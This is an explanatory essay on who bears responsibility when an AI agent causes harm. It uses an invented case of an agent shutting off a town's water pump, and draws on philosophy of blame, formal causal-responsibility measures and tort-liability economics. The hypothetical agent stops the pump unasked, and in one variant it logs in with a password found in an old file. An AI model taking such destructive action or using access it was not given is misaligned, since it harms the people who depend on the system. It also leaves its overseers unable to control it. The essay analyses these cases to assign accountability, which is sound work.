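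Sparrow also doubts that we could hold the machine itself responsible. He argues that holding someone responsible only makes sense if we could punish them, and that punishment must cause suffering that could move us to pity. We could dock a robot's wages or destroy it, but it is hard to believe that it would suffer. If it did, it would count as one of our soldiers, and sending it would no longer spare soldiers' lives. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

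Sparrow compares these machines to child soldiers, who make real decisions but can't fully understand what they are doing. Their commanders don't control them, and Sparrow says nobody is responsible when they kill civilians. Many readers will think the commander who gave a child a rifle is to blame. The International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga in 2012 for conscripting children and using them to fight. Sparrow could reply that the conviction was for using the children, not for each killing they committed. Even so, it shows that we can blame people for giving a dangerous decision to someone unfit to make it, without claiming that they made the decision themselves.

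Sparrow's argument also depends on how autonomous the machine is. He accepts that if "autonomous" only means somewhat unpredictable, the comparison with artillery may be close enough to hold the officer responsible. By that reasoning, someone who regards C's agent as unpredictable software should blame whoever sent it into action. To find a responsibility gap in the pump case, one would have to believe that the agent was pursuing its own ends when it stopped the pump.

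Other philosophers have looked for a person who could be held responsible. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone could accept responsibility in advance, in exchange for the prestige of a high office. That would answer Sparrow's worry about fairness, because that person would have agreed to it. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looks to the military chain of command, which already distributes responsibility among people of different ranks. A company could copy either arrangement. But if C appointed a manager to answer for its agents without the power to inspect them or turn them off, that manager would only be a scapegoat.

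Sparrow's claim about the machine has critics too. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, propose making some AI agents subject to sanctions without settling whether they are conscious. They draw on maritime law, under which a court can seize and sell a ship when its owner is out of reach. A court might similarly seize an agent's funds. This could help when an agent is still running after its owner is gone, but the households in our town know where to find C. Taking money from software also wouldn't show that it deserved blame.

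### Dividing the gap, or denying it

"Gap" can mean several things, and some are easier to close than others. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four:

- In a *culpability gap*, people do harm together but each has a legitimate excuse. This is the gap that Matthias and Sparrow described.
- In a *moral accountability gap*, people can't explain their own decisions to one another, like a doctor who can't tell a patient why the software suggested a diagnosis.
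- A *public accountability gap* is the same problem between public bodies and citizens.
- In an *active responsibility gap*, the people who design or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or aren't able or motivated to carry it out.

The pump case could involve all four gaps if C belongs to the town, and closing one wouldn't necessarily close the others. A full log of the agent's commands would help C explain the accident but wouldn't show that anyone was at fault. If the law made C pay for the damage regardless of fault, the households would be compensated but might never learn why the water stopped.

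Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also think that some culpability gaps close once we look at what people knew about their own ignorance. If a car company's manager puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can adequately predict its behaviour, the manager "could and should have known better". This is a good answer to Matthias, because even if a machine's unpredictability excuses people for not foreseeing an accident, it doesn't excuse them for using the machine where an accident would be serious. C knew that it was connecting software it couldn't inspect to a town's water supply.

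Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a gap at all, because he sees moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can accommodate new kinds of technology. Others accept that gaps exist but don't find them alarming. Simpson and Müller, as discussed by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, point out that bridges sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions, and we accept that nobody is to blame. Engineers have a fairly good idea of what precautions are reasonable for a bridge, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that people disagree about what precautions are reasonable for AI agents.

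Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, also accepts the gaps, but argues that our practices of blame do harm and that the benefits we want from them, such as better behaviour, don't depend on anyone deserving blame. Gogoshin cites Peter Königs, who thinks that penalties aimed at preventing future harm can satisfy the public's wish for justice without retribution. If that is right, a town could require C to change its procedures, and even fine it, without first deciding how much blame it deserves. But to penalise the right company, the town would still have to find out what each one did, which is most of what it would need to know to assign blame.

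### Why one party's blame need not reduce another's

In practice, there are more often too many candidates for responsibility than too few. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this difficulty, known as the problem of many hands, in a 1980 article about public officials. According to Singhal, Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996, listing it first among four barriers to accountability. Another was the habit of blaming the computer.

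Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that assigning more blame to one party does not leave less for another, following the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who wrote that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie". If two assassins shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither assassin's blame is halved because the other also fired. Kiener also cites Alex Kaiserman's principle that the degree of a person's responsibility depends only on facts about that person, the outcome and the relation between them.

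This principle helps explain why C looks less blameworthy once we learn that A hid its test results. C looks less blameworthy because it lacked information it needed, not because some of its blame shifted to A. If C had read about similar shutdowns in the news and connected the pump anyway, A's silence would make A more blameworthy without reducing C's blame.

The assassins are an easy case because each did enough to kill the man. Accidents with AI usually need several contributions. Kiener imagines a self-driving car whose software, written by Carol, speeds up when it mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan has fitted the car with tyres that save fuel but grip poorly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused a crash alone. Some philosophers hold that responsibility should be proportional to causal contribution. On that view, Carol and Dan might each bear less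 than each assassin. Kiener allows for this but adds that whether they do depends on one's theory of causation. So one party's blame need not reduce another's, though adding contributors may sometimes make a difference.

In Kiener's view, Carol and Dan both have to answer for the crash even if neither was at fault, because they contributed to a kind of harm that they had a duty to guard against. The idea comes from an example by Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through sheer bad luck. We don't blame the driver, but it would be appalling if he told the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened. If A, B and C all had duties to guard against this kind of failure, they would all owe the town an account too. Kiener concludes that AI gives us an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap.

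A defender of the gap can object that answering questions isn't the same as being to blame, so the culpability gap remains. Kiener asks in response why we would need blame once everyone had answered. That seems right for real accidents, where an explanation and perhaps an apology are all that anyone could fairly demand. If the answers reveal that somebody was careless, that person is to blame and there was no gap.

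This changes what "primary" responsibility can mean. Blame isn't a fixed sum like compensation, where C pays less if A pays more, so it makes little sense to ask whether C bears more than half of the blame. We can still ask whether C is *more* to blame than A, but both might be very much to blame, or equally to blame. Finding that C bears primary responsibility would then tell us almost nothing about how much blame A deserves. Kiener suggests also using a ranking to decide whom the victims should approach first.

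Some such order is necessary, because responsibility that falls on everyone may be useless in practice. Happe and colleagues discuss Luciano Floridi's 2016 proposal for harms that arise from many small actions, each morally neutral in itself. It assigns full responsibility, by default, to everyone who was causally relevant, whatever they intended. Unless overridden, this default would cover the people who ranked A's outputs and perhaps the engineer who once installed the pump. According to Kiener, this creates a dilemma, because we can't hold so many people to account and picking out a few would be arbitrary. A party could resolve it by volunteering to take responsibility, which gives everyone else permission to hold that party to account. C would be a natural volunteer, because the households already know it. If nobody volunteers, people tend to pick someone anyway.

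### The moral crumple zone

People often blame whoever was nearest to the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for cases in which the blame for an automated system's failure falls on a person who had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology.

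On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, who was behind the wheel to take over if necessary, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, and some months earlier it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

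Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Uber had developed the driving system, fitted it to the car and run the tests, so there was no other AI company to share the blame. The only person who faced criminal charges was Vasquez, an employee with no say in any of those decisions. That looks like a moral crumple zone, but not a pure example, because Vasquez could have braked, watching the road was her job, and the investigators named her inattention as the probable cause. They also criticised Uber for supervising its test drivers poorly and for doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying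 attention to automation that usually works. If blaming one party doesn't reduce the blame on another, her failure doesn't excuse the company that designed her job. The criminal outcome doesn't settle the moral question, because a prosecutor has to consider what a particular statute covers and what can be proved.

Singhal thinks the pattern is often reversed with today's AI models, and the machine becomes the crumple zone when people say it went rogue. The two patterns can occur together. After the pump stops, for example, A might call the model's behaviour a rare anomaly while C disciplines the employee who asked for lower electricity bills.

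C might also respond by requiring an employee to approve every command. Happe and colleagues warn that people who rely on a model's judgement may approve destructive operations even when their job is to catch them. An employee who has to approve hundreds of commands in a shift, with a few seconds for each and no description of what the pump supplies, will probably approve a harmful one eventually. The approval step would then have done little to protect the town, but C could name the employee in the accident report as the person who approved the command.

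## Measuring each party's causal contribution

C's accident report would show which person acted last, but not how much each party contributed to the dry taps. Computer scientists and philosophers have built formal models that assign a number to each contribution. The basic numbers measure causal responsibility, and a further calculation accounts for what each party knew.

### The but-for test and its repair

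Courts in injury cases commonly ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. To apply this test to the pump, suppose each company supplied one factor. A's model issued the stop command, C connected the agent to the pump, and B's service passed the command on without waiting for anyone to approve it. C could also have required approval, but we assign the missing step to B to keep the sums simple. If any one factor had been missing, the water would have kept running, so all three companies count as causes under the test.

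The but-for test gives the wrong answer when there is a backup. Suppose there is no approval step, and the agent's command can reach the pump by two routes, one connected by C and the other by a contractor who manages the station's electricity. The command goes out over both, and either is enough to stop the motor. The taps would still have run dry if only one connection had been missing, so the test clears both C and the contractor and leaves A as the only cause. That can't be right, because the agent could not have affected the pump unless somebody had connected it.

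Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, repaired the test by letting us change other facts before we ask the question. Roughly, an act is an actual cause of a harm if it meets three conditions:

1. The act and the harm both happened.
2. We can find some setting of the other facts in which the harm depends on the act, without interfering with the process that actually produced the harm.
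3. The description of the act contains nothing superfluous, so "connecting the pump and sneezing" doesn't count.

C's connection meets the second condition because, without the contractor's connection, whether the taps ran dry would depend on C's. The contractor's connection meets it in the same way, so both connections are causes, along with A's command.

The restriction in the second condition matters when one route is faster. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits it first. Only Suzy's throw is a cause, because Billy's rock never hit the intact bottle. Likewise, if the command arrived over C's connection while the contractor's copy was still on its way, only C's connection caused the stoppage. Halpern (2014) explains in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that we can draw this conclusion only if our model includes a fact that differs between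 the two stories, such as which side a bullet entered from. If nobody logged the arrival times at the pump, we couldn't tell which connection caused the stoppage.

### Degrees of responsibility

Halpern and Pearl's definition only sorts acts into causes and non-causes. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* (2004) added a scale. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other facts we would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. An act that isn't a cause scores 0. Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets six votes to five, each of the six could have changed the result alone, so *k* is 0 and each scores 1. If the vote is 11–0, five others would have to switch sides before any one vote mattered, so each voter scores 1/6.

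When the harm would not have happened without the command, the connection and the missing approval step, parties A, B and C each score 1 and none of them is primary. The scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, which fits Kiener's view that one party's responsibility doesn't reduce another's.

With two connections, A scores 1 while C and the contractor score 1/2 each, because removing one connection makes the other decisive. The difference comes from the backup, not from the parties' roles, so it isn't good evidence against the view that whoever connected the system is primarily responsible. If C had sent the task to models from two developers and set up the pump to obey either, and both had answered "off", C would score 1 and each developer 1/2.

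It is also strange that C's score falls from 1 to 1/2 because somebody else made the same mistake. With ten such connections it would fall to 1/10. Halpern admits that the definition is naive and suggests variants, such as 1/2<sup>*k*</sup> or a version that weights some facts more than others. The first would make C's score fall faster, and the second would require somebody to choose the weights.

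### Dividing a fixed total

Other researchers want shares that add up to a fixed total. They use the *Shapley value*, originally a method from economics for fairly dividing jointly earned money. In simple cases like these, we add the parties' acts one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, one party's act makes the acts so far enough to cause the harm. A party's Shapley value is the fraction of orders in which its act does this.

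When all three factors are necessary, whoever comes last completes the set. A, B and C each come last in two of the six orders, so each gets 1/3. With two connections, the orders work out like this:

| Order | Who completes the set |
|---|---|
| A, C, contractor | C |
| A, contractor, C | Contractor |
| C, A, contractor | A |
| Contractor, A, C | A |
| C, contractor, A | A |
| Contractor, C, A | A |

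A therefore gets 2/3, and C and the contractor get 1/6 each.

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) states that the Shapley value is the only way to divide a group's blame that has several desirable properties, such as giving equal shares to parties who contribute equally. However, the shares depend on what we count. If we add the employee's request as a fourth necessary factor, everyone's share drops to 1/4, though each degree of responsibility stays at 1. If the approval step was C's job, as in the original story, C supplied two of the three factors. Dividing by factor then gives C 2/3 and A 1/3, while dividing by company gives them half each.

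*From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) suggests that the exact value of a responsibility measure may mean nothing by itself but can still be used to rank causes. In this case, even the ranking depends on how the contributions are counted. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) mentions a different worry, that Shapley values may assign more blame to whoever contributes more to a shared task. A model that did most of the work at the pumping station might receive more blame for that reason alone.

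### What each party could have done

So far, each factor has been either present or absent. In practice, A can only make harmful commands rarer, and an approval step sometimes fails. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) adapts the Shapley value to cases like this. In its example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. If they had braked, the first car would still have failed to stop with probability 0.2, and the second with probability 0.6.

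Mu and Najib assign a causal contribution of 0.64 to the first car and 0.24 to the second, because the first was better able to prevent the crash. The 0.64 is the average increase in crash risk from the first car's failure to brake, calculated with and without the second car braking. If the second car had braked, the risk would have risen from 0.12 to 0.6. Because it didn't, the risk rose from 0.2 to 1. The remaining 0.12 is assigned to neither car, because that risk would have existed even if both had braked.

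We can do the same for the pump with invented figures. Leave B out, and suppose that the stoppage was certain given what A and C actually did. The shares then depend on what each company could have done instead:

| What A could have done | What C could have done | A's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model better, halving the risk | Add an approval step that stops 9 in 10 harmful commands | 0.275 | 0.675 |
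| Train the model better, halving the risk | Add an approval step that stops 1 in 10 | 0.475 | 0.075 |
| Train the model better, halving the risk | Leave the pump unconnected | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Not release the model | Leave the pump unconnected | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first row, C contributed more than twice as much as A. In the second, C's staff approve almost everything they see, so an approval step would have made little difference and A bears most of the responsibility. It would be odd to excuse C because its staff are inattentive, and we can avoid this by counting the fact that C could also have left the pump alone. But A could have kept its model off the market, and if we count that too, the shares are equal.

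So this method favours the connection argument only if we compare C's option of not connecting the pump with something less drastic than A withholding the model. That is arguably the fairer comparison, because withholding the model would have deprived every other customer of it, whereas leaving the pump unconnected would only have inconvenienced C. But this is a judgement about what we can reasonably ask of each company, and someone has to make it before the calculation starts. Mu and Najib say they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility.

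### Blame and what the parties believed

Chockler and Halpern define a party's degree of *blame* as the degree of responsibility it should have expected to bear, given what it believed before it acted. In their example, only one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

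Suppose C connects the pump thinking there is a 1% chance that the model will issue a harmful stop command. C's connection will score 1 if the command comes and 0 if it doesn't, since there will then be no harm. C's degree of blame is therefore 0.01. If A tells C that the true rate is 5% and C connects the pump anyway, C's degree of blame rises to 0.05, although the connection and the accident are the same.

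Whoever applies the formula has to choose which beliefs to put into it. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. Relative to what the doctor believed, the degree of blame is 0. But a lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known about a well-documented side effect, and relative to that knowledge the degree of blame is high. If A had published the 5% figure and C hadn't read it, we could similarly assign C a degree of blame of 0.05. After the accident C knows that the command came, and relative to that knowledge its degree of blame is 1. Different legal theories have used what people believed, what they should have believed and what they learned afterwards.

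A's degree of blame depends on what it expected its customers to do. Suppose A knew the 5% rate and expected one water company in five to connect the model without an approval step. Its degree of blame for this town losing its water is then 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.01. But if A sells the model to 100 water companies and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one town loses its water is about 63%, so A's degree of blame for that outcome is about 0.63. A developer can therefore have a low degree of blame for each accident but a high one for at least one accident happening.

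Unlike degrees of responsibility, degrees of blame also distinguish between kinds of access. In the version where the agent finds an engineer's password in an old file, C's degree of responsibility is still 1, because the harm depended on the exposed file just as it depended on the connection in the original story. But if C could reasonably have estimated the chance of such a break-in at one in 10,000, its degree of blame is only 0.0001.

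Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out intentions and the alternatives that a person had, so these measures are not moral blame in the full sense. An engineer who connected the pump hoping that the agent would stop the pump would get the same 0.01 as a merely careless one, if both thought the command equally unlikely.

Friedenberg and Halpern use a measure that includes alternatives and their cost. It multiplies the amount by which another action would have reduced the risk by (*N* − extra cost)/*N*, so cost is less of an excuse when *N* is larger. If an approval step would have cut the risk from 5% to 1% at a cost of 10 units, C's blameworthiness relative to that alternative is 0.036 when *N* is 100 and 0.02 when *N* is 20. The formula doesn't specify *N*, and the right value depends on the situation.

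They also show how this measure can fail for groups. A hundred fishermen share a lake, and if ten or more overfish, all the fish will die. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so each believes his own restraint would make no difference. They all overfish and the fish die, yet under this measure each fisherman's blameworthiness is close to 0. C and the contractor would have the same excuse if each had known that the other would connect the pump anyway. So would a developer who expects a rival to release a similar model.

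Friedenberg and Halpern propose assessing the group first, by how hard it would have been for its members to coordinate, and then dividing the result using Shapley values. C and the contractor could easily have phoned each other. Competing developers would find it harder to reach an agreement, so on this account they would have a stronger excuse.

### Picking out one cause

People usually name a single cause even when a formal model finds several. In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) propose that people choose the best cause by considering what is normal, and experiments on ordinary causal judgements support this. For each candidate cause, we imagine a situation in which it is absent and the harm doesn't happen. The best cause is the one whose imagined situation is most normal. A waterworks where a person approves pump commands is quite normal. If a language model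 that never issues an unwanted command is rare, the missing approval step is a better cause than A's training.

But "normal" can mean common or correct. If most water companies connected agents without an approval step, C would have done what is common and still have ignored CISA's advice. Halpern and Hitchcock combine both meanings in one ranking. *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) criticises this and proposes treating norms separately, which would at least show that C's action in this example was normal in only one sense.

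Norms are even harder to avoid with omissions. Halpern imagines a hospital with 100 doctors, any of whom could have treated a patient called Billy, but none of whom did. We want to say that only the doctor assigned to Billy caused him to stay ill. The model gives that answer once we specify that doctors normally treat only their own patients. In the pump case, B, C and perhaps the controller's manufacturer could all have added an approval step. Before we can say whose omission caused the harm, we have to say whose job it was to add the step, which is much of what the companies would be arguing about.

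Some philosophers think we shouldn't single out causes. John Stuart Mill held that the real cause is the whole set of conditions, and David Lewis called singling one out "invidious discrimination". Halpern and Hitchcock reply that once we have chosen suitable variables, there are objective facts about what would happen if we changed them. In their view, naming an actual cause is a different activity, and values enter into it because it helps us decide whom to hold responsible or what to correct. They had already accepted in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) that the choice of variables makes such judgements subjective. Halpern also acknowledges the worry that appealing to normality gives the modeller too much freedom, because a suitable ranking of what is normal can make any causal claim false.

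This limits what causation can contribute to an argument about blame. If C is "the" cause because it broke a safety norm, calling it the cause adds nothing to the complaint that it broke the norm. We also need to identify the norm without relying on a judgment about what caused the harm. As Halpern and Hitchcock point out, a rule such as "don't cause problems" is no help, because we can't tell who broke it until we know who caused the problem. CISA's guidance meets this requirement, but a rule against connecting agents that go on to cause harm would not.

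### Tracing an agent's actions to the parties

Two proposals from 2026 apply ideas of this kind to AI agents. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agent systems keep records detailed enough for investigators to calculate each party's share of responsibility. A party's causal contribution is the probability of the harm given what happened, minus the probability if we remove or neutralise that party's decisions. The contribution counts only if a reasonably informed company in the same role could have foreseen the harm. Each party's share is proportional to its contribution that counts. The parties' shares and a remainder for institutions, such as those that set standards or certify systems, add up to 1.

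In the pump example with three necessary factors, each company made the same difference to the probability of harm. If all three could have foreseen the harm, they get equal shares, but the rule doesn't determine the share left for institutions. If we give institutions 0.1, each company gets 0.3. Foreseeability is also a yes-or-no matter, so a company that expected a 1% risk could count the same as one that knew of a 5% risk.

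The *responsibility tensor* is a three-way table of such scores, with one for each combination of party, harm and dimension. The dimensions include law, ethics and professional standards, and a party's overall share is a weighted average across them. Hu and colleagues leave the weights to whoever governs the agent's field. They also say that people must make and document decisions about foreseeability, authority and obligation before the system is deployed. They regard this as an advantage because it brings disagreements about values into the open.

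In Hu and colleagues' worked example, monitoring software followed an agent as it browsed the web. It flagged a poorly targeted search and a detour to an outside search engine as signs that the task was likely to fail. The researchers attribute the search to the developer of one of the agent's add-on skills, who hadn't limited what the skill could retrieve, and the detour to the platform operator, which hadn't restricted where the agent could go. Their experiments show that software can spot many failing runs early. But the monitor only estimated the risk of failure, and the researchers themselves attributed each warning sign to a company.

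Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, instead uses Promise Theory to examine what each part of the system promises. The theory starts from the rule that nobody can make a promise on another's behalf. The Downstream Principle follows from this rule and makes whoever receives something responsible for accepting it. The model is responsible for accepting a prompt and answering it. The wrapper (the software around the model) is responsible for accepting the answer and acting on it, however inappropriate. The tools are responsible for what they allow the wrapper to do. Burgess gives the wrapper's owner "ultimate responsibility" for it, and the end user "final responsibility" for using the service at all.

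This is the closest that either proposal comes to the connection argument. B's wrapper accepted the word "off" and the pump's controller accepted the credential that C had supplied, so the principle shifts responsibility away from A and towards B and C. However, it also assigns a lot of responsibility to C's employee, who chose to use the service and may have known less about it than anyone else involved.

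Burgess still allows for blaming those further up the chain. One has to ask whether the programmers promised reasonable safeguards and kept that promise, and evidence of negligent policies could shift the balance of blame. Burgess expects most cases to end in a compromise based on a reasonable assessment of several parties, with courts or other independent arbitrators still having to settle disputes. If A had promised that its model would never shut down equipment unasked, a court could weigh that broken promise against C's decision to rely on it, but Burgess offers no scale for comparing the two.

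## Who can prevent the harm most cheaply, and how contracts move the cost

Economists who study accidents mostly ask which legal rule would lead people to take the precautions that are worth their cost, rather than who is to blame. On this approach, C might have to pay for the dry taps because it could easily have prevented them, even if A behaved worse. This gives the connection argument a different defence. Perhaps the company that connects an agent should be liable because it can prevent the harm more cheaply than anyone else.

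### The least-cost avoider

Early writers in this field, notably the legal scholar Guido Calabresi in 1970, looked for the *least-cost avoider*, the party that can prevent an accident at the lowest cost. Shavell notes in *Liability for Accidents* (2005) that this idea assumes each party could prevent the accident on its own. It is best for one party to act and the others to do nothing only if that assumption holds. Approval steps and better training only make harmful commands rarer, so it can be worth paying for both.

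In an invented example, each deployment of an agent has a 2% chance of causing a $100,000 loss, so the expected loss is $2,000. The integrator can cut the risk by 90% with an approval step that costs $50. The developer can cut it by 60% by retraining the model, which costs $1 million however many customers use it. The two precautions work independently, so 4% of the original risk remains with both in place.

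The integrator should always add the approval step. It saves $1,800 if the developer has done nothing, and it still saves $720 if the developer has retrained the model. Whether the developer should act depends on the number of customers. Once approval steps have cut the expected loss to $200, retraining saves another $120 per deployment, so it pays for itself only above about 8,300 deployments. The table adds the cost of the precautions to the expected loss that remains, per deployment:

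| Who takes precautions | With 5,000 deployments | With 20,000 deployments |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Developer only | $1,000 | $850 |
| Integrators only | $250 | $250 |
| Both | $330 | $180 |

Only the integrators should act if there are 5,000 deployments, but the developer should act too if there are 20,000, although the integrators' precaution is still more effective.

The answer also depends on how careful the integrators are. If one in five skips the approval step, retraining saves an average of $336 per deployment and pays for itself with more than about 3,000 deployments. If all of them skip it, retraining saves $1,200 per deployment and pays for itself with more than about 830. So a developer that knows its customers are careless can't justify doing nothing on the grounds that they could have prevented the harm for less.

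Who can prevent the harm most cheaply also depends on how the agent gets access. An approval step on the pump tool won't stop an agent that logs in to the controller with a password it found. C could have secured that password, but if C's old files are full of passwords, retraining by A may be the cheapest precaution.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under *strict liability*, whoever causes the harm pays for it, however careful they were. Under *negligence*, they pay only if they took less care than a court requires. In Shavell's basic model, both rules lead to the right amount of care. If C is strictly liable, it bears the whole expected loss, so it will spend $50 to save $1,800. If C is liable only for negligence and the courts require an approval step, it will spend the $50 to avoid liability.

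Courts need more information to apply the negligence rule than to apply strict liability. They have to work out what an approval step costs, how much it helps, and what C actually did. Some precautions are hard to observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, and a court would find it just as hard to tell how attentively C's staff read each command before approving it. Strict liability gives C a reason to make sure they read attentively even if no court could find out whether they did.

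The other difference, which Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) first worked out, concerns how much of a risky activity people choose to do. Under negligence, courts look at how carefully somebody acted and mostly ignore how often. Suppose an agent would be worth $150 to a water company. If the company spends $50 on an approval step, it isn't negligent and so isn't liable for the harm, which means it gains $100 by using the agent. But the town still faces an expected loss of $200, so the company and the town together are $100 worse off. Under strict liability the company would have to bear the $200, and it wouldn't connect the agent to the pump.

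The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has used similar reasoning to argue for strict liability for the developers of the most advanced models. To prove negligence, a plaintiff has to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken, and Weil thinks there may be none when a model does something that current science can't predict or prevent. Ramakrishnan (2026) replies in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that a court can find it negligent to release such a model at all. The paper cites a 1951 English case in which Lord Reid said that people shouldn't play cricket on a ground if they can't do so without creating a substantial risk.

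That is a good answer when the danger is large and obvious. It helps less when thousands of water companies each gain $100 from a deployment that imposes an expected loss of $200, because a court would have to measure the benefit of each deployment fairly precisely to see that it wasn't worthwhile.

### More than one company to pay

If C alone is strictly liable, it will add the approval step, but A has no direct reason to retrain its model. If A alone is liable, A may retrain, but C has no reason to spend the $50. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that when several parties can each reduce a risk, any party not exposed to liability will invest too little in doing so. It objects that the person who approves an agent's last step is exposed to liability while the designer of the memory system that caused the error is not.

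Splitting compensation only partly solves this. Even if, as Kiener argues, blame is not a fixed amount to be divided, compensation is, and a party that pays a smaller share has less incentive to prevent the loss. Suppose A and C each pay half of every loss, and there are 10,000 deployments with approval steps. Retraining would cost $1 million and save $1.2 million, but A would save only $600,000 of that, so it wouldn't retrain. C would still add the approval step, since half of the $1,800 saving is far more than the $50 cost.

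A negligence rule can avoid this problem by making a company pay the whole loss if only that company was careless. But to decide whether A should have retrained its model, a court would need to know how many deployments there were and how many of A's other customers used approval steps.

### Proposals for AI agents

The simplest proposal is to hold one party liable. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an online forum post, proposes that anyone who deploys a model be liable for its actions as if they had acted themselves, under both criminal and civil law. The stated reason is that the party most able to prevent harm will then spend money on preventing it. If that party could escape liability by showing that it was not at fault, it might instead spend the money on procedures that make it look blameless.

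The post uses "deploying" to mean running the model, so it doesn't support the connection argument, although it sounds as if it does. For instance, if Google runs another company's model on its own hardware, Google is responsible. In the pump case, A would be liable if the model runs on A's servers, or B if B runs its own copy, but apparently not C. The liable company couldn't install C's approval step itself, but it could refuse to serve customers who left the step out.

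One commenter objected that if your dog bites someone, you should pay the medical bills, but the law shouldn't treat you as if you had bitten them yourself. This is a strong objection to the criminal part of the proposal, but it doesn't apply to the civil part, which would provide most of the financial incentive.

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) thinks that agents fit into ordinary tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, with some refinements. Herbosch starts from the victims. A patient who doesn't know the doctor used AI can't take precautions against it, and neither can a cyclist hit by a partly self-driving car. Such people need a claim against both the developer and the deployer, here C. The households in the town are in the same position.

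Herbosch argues that developers should usually be strictly liable, because this gives them a reason to improve their agents and warn customers about them. Herbosch makes exceptions for harm that results from a deployer's informed and voluntary decision to rely on the agent, and for harm from systems that bring large benefits to people who don't pay for them, such as cars that make the roads safer for everyone. In those cases an insurance scheme or public subsidy could cover part of the loss.

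Deployers would be liable for negligence, and the more they knew, the more care they would owe. A doctor who uses a simple classification tool and understands its limits would be close to strictly liable, but the owner of a self-driving car can't be expected to foresee everything that might go wrong. Herbosch doesn't want a deployer's negligence to release the developer from liability, because developers would then focus on proving that the deployer was negligent.

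This arrangement resembles the moral presumption that C is most to blame unless somebody misled it. Its weakness is that A can write a warning much more cheaply than it can retrain a model, so A might send C a long list of everything that could conceivably go wrong. C would then count as well informed without being any better at using the agent safely.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) instead assigns responsibility by the type of failure. The agent's provider is responsible when the agent acts outside its authorised scope or when the provider keeps inadequate logs. The platform the agent connects to is responsible for careless authentication. The account holder is responsible for fraudulent instructions and for knowingly overriding required warnings. If the agent used an engineer's password, B would be responsible as its provider. If C had switched off a confirmation that B required, C would be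 responsible. In the original story nobody required a confirmation, and the closest item on the list is "unsafe automation" under the provider's control, which again points to B. So assigning responsibility to the party best placed to prevent the harm doesn't always make the integrator responsible.

### Liability and the search for risks

All these rules work better if developers know what their models are likely to do. *Operational Agency* would reduce a developer's liability when a user deliberately bypasses robust safeguards, but would treat the developer as knowing about any risk identified in its own logs or internal assessments. That seems fair, but it gives the developer a reason to assess its models less.

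Ramakrishnan regards this as a basic problem with using liability to govern AI. If a company tests its product and finds a danger, anyone who later sues may be able to use the results to show that the product can cause that kind of harm and that the company knew. In the United States, showing that the company knew can lead to punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation as punishment. Testing can also help a company prove that it was careful, which gives it some reason to test. But if A never checks whether its model shuts down equipment unasked, it will have no damaging test results to hand over.

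One commenter on the no-fault proposal saw this as an argument for strict liability. If a company has to pay whether or not it was careless, evidence of carelessness can't make its legal position worse. Ramakrishnan thinks this would solve at most part of the problem. The company could still face punitive damages, and evidence that the model caused the harm would become even more damaging to it, because a victim would need to prove little else.

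Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to let people download a model or only use it through the developer's servers, which keep logs. After a cyberattack, victims would find it harder to prove that the attacker had used the model if it had been downloaded, so allowing downloads, the riskier choice, gives the developer some protection from lawsuits. This is true under either rule, but under negligence a court could also count the choice of release against the developer.

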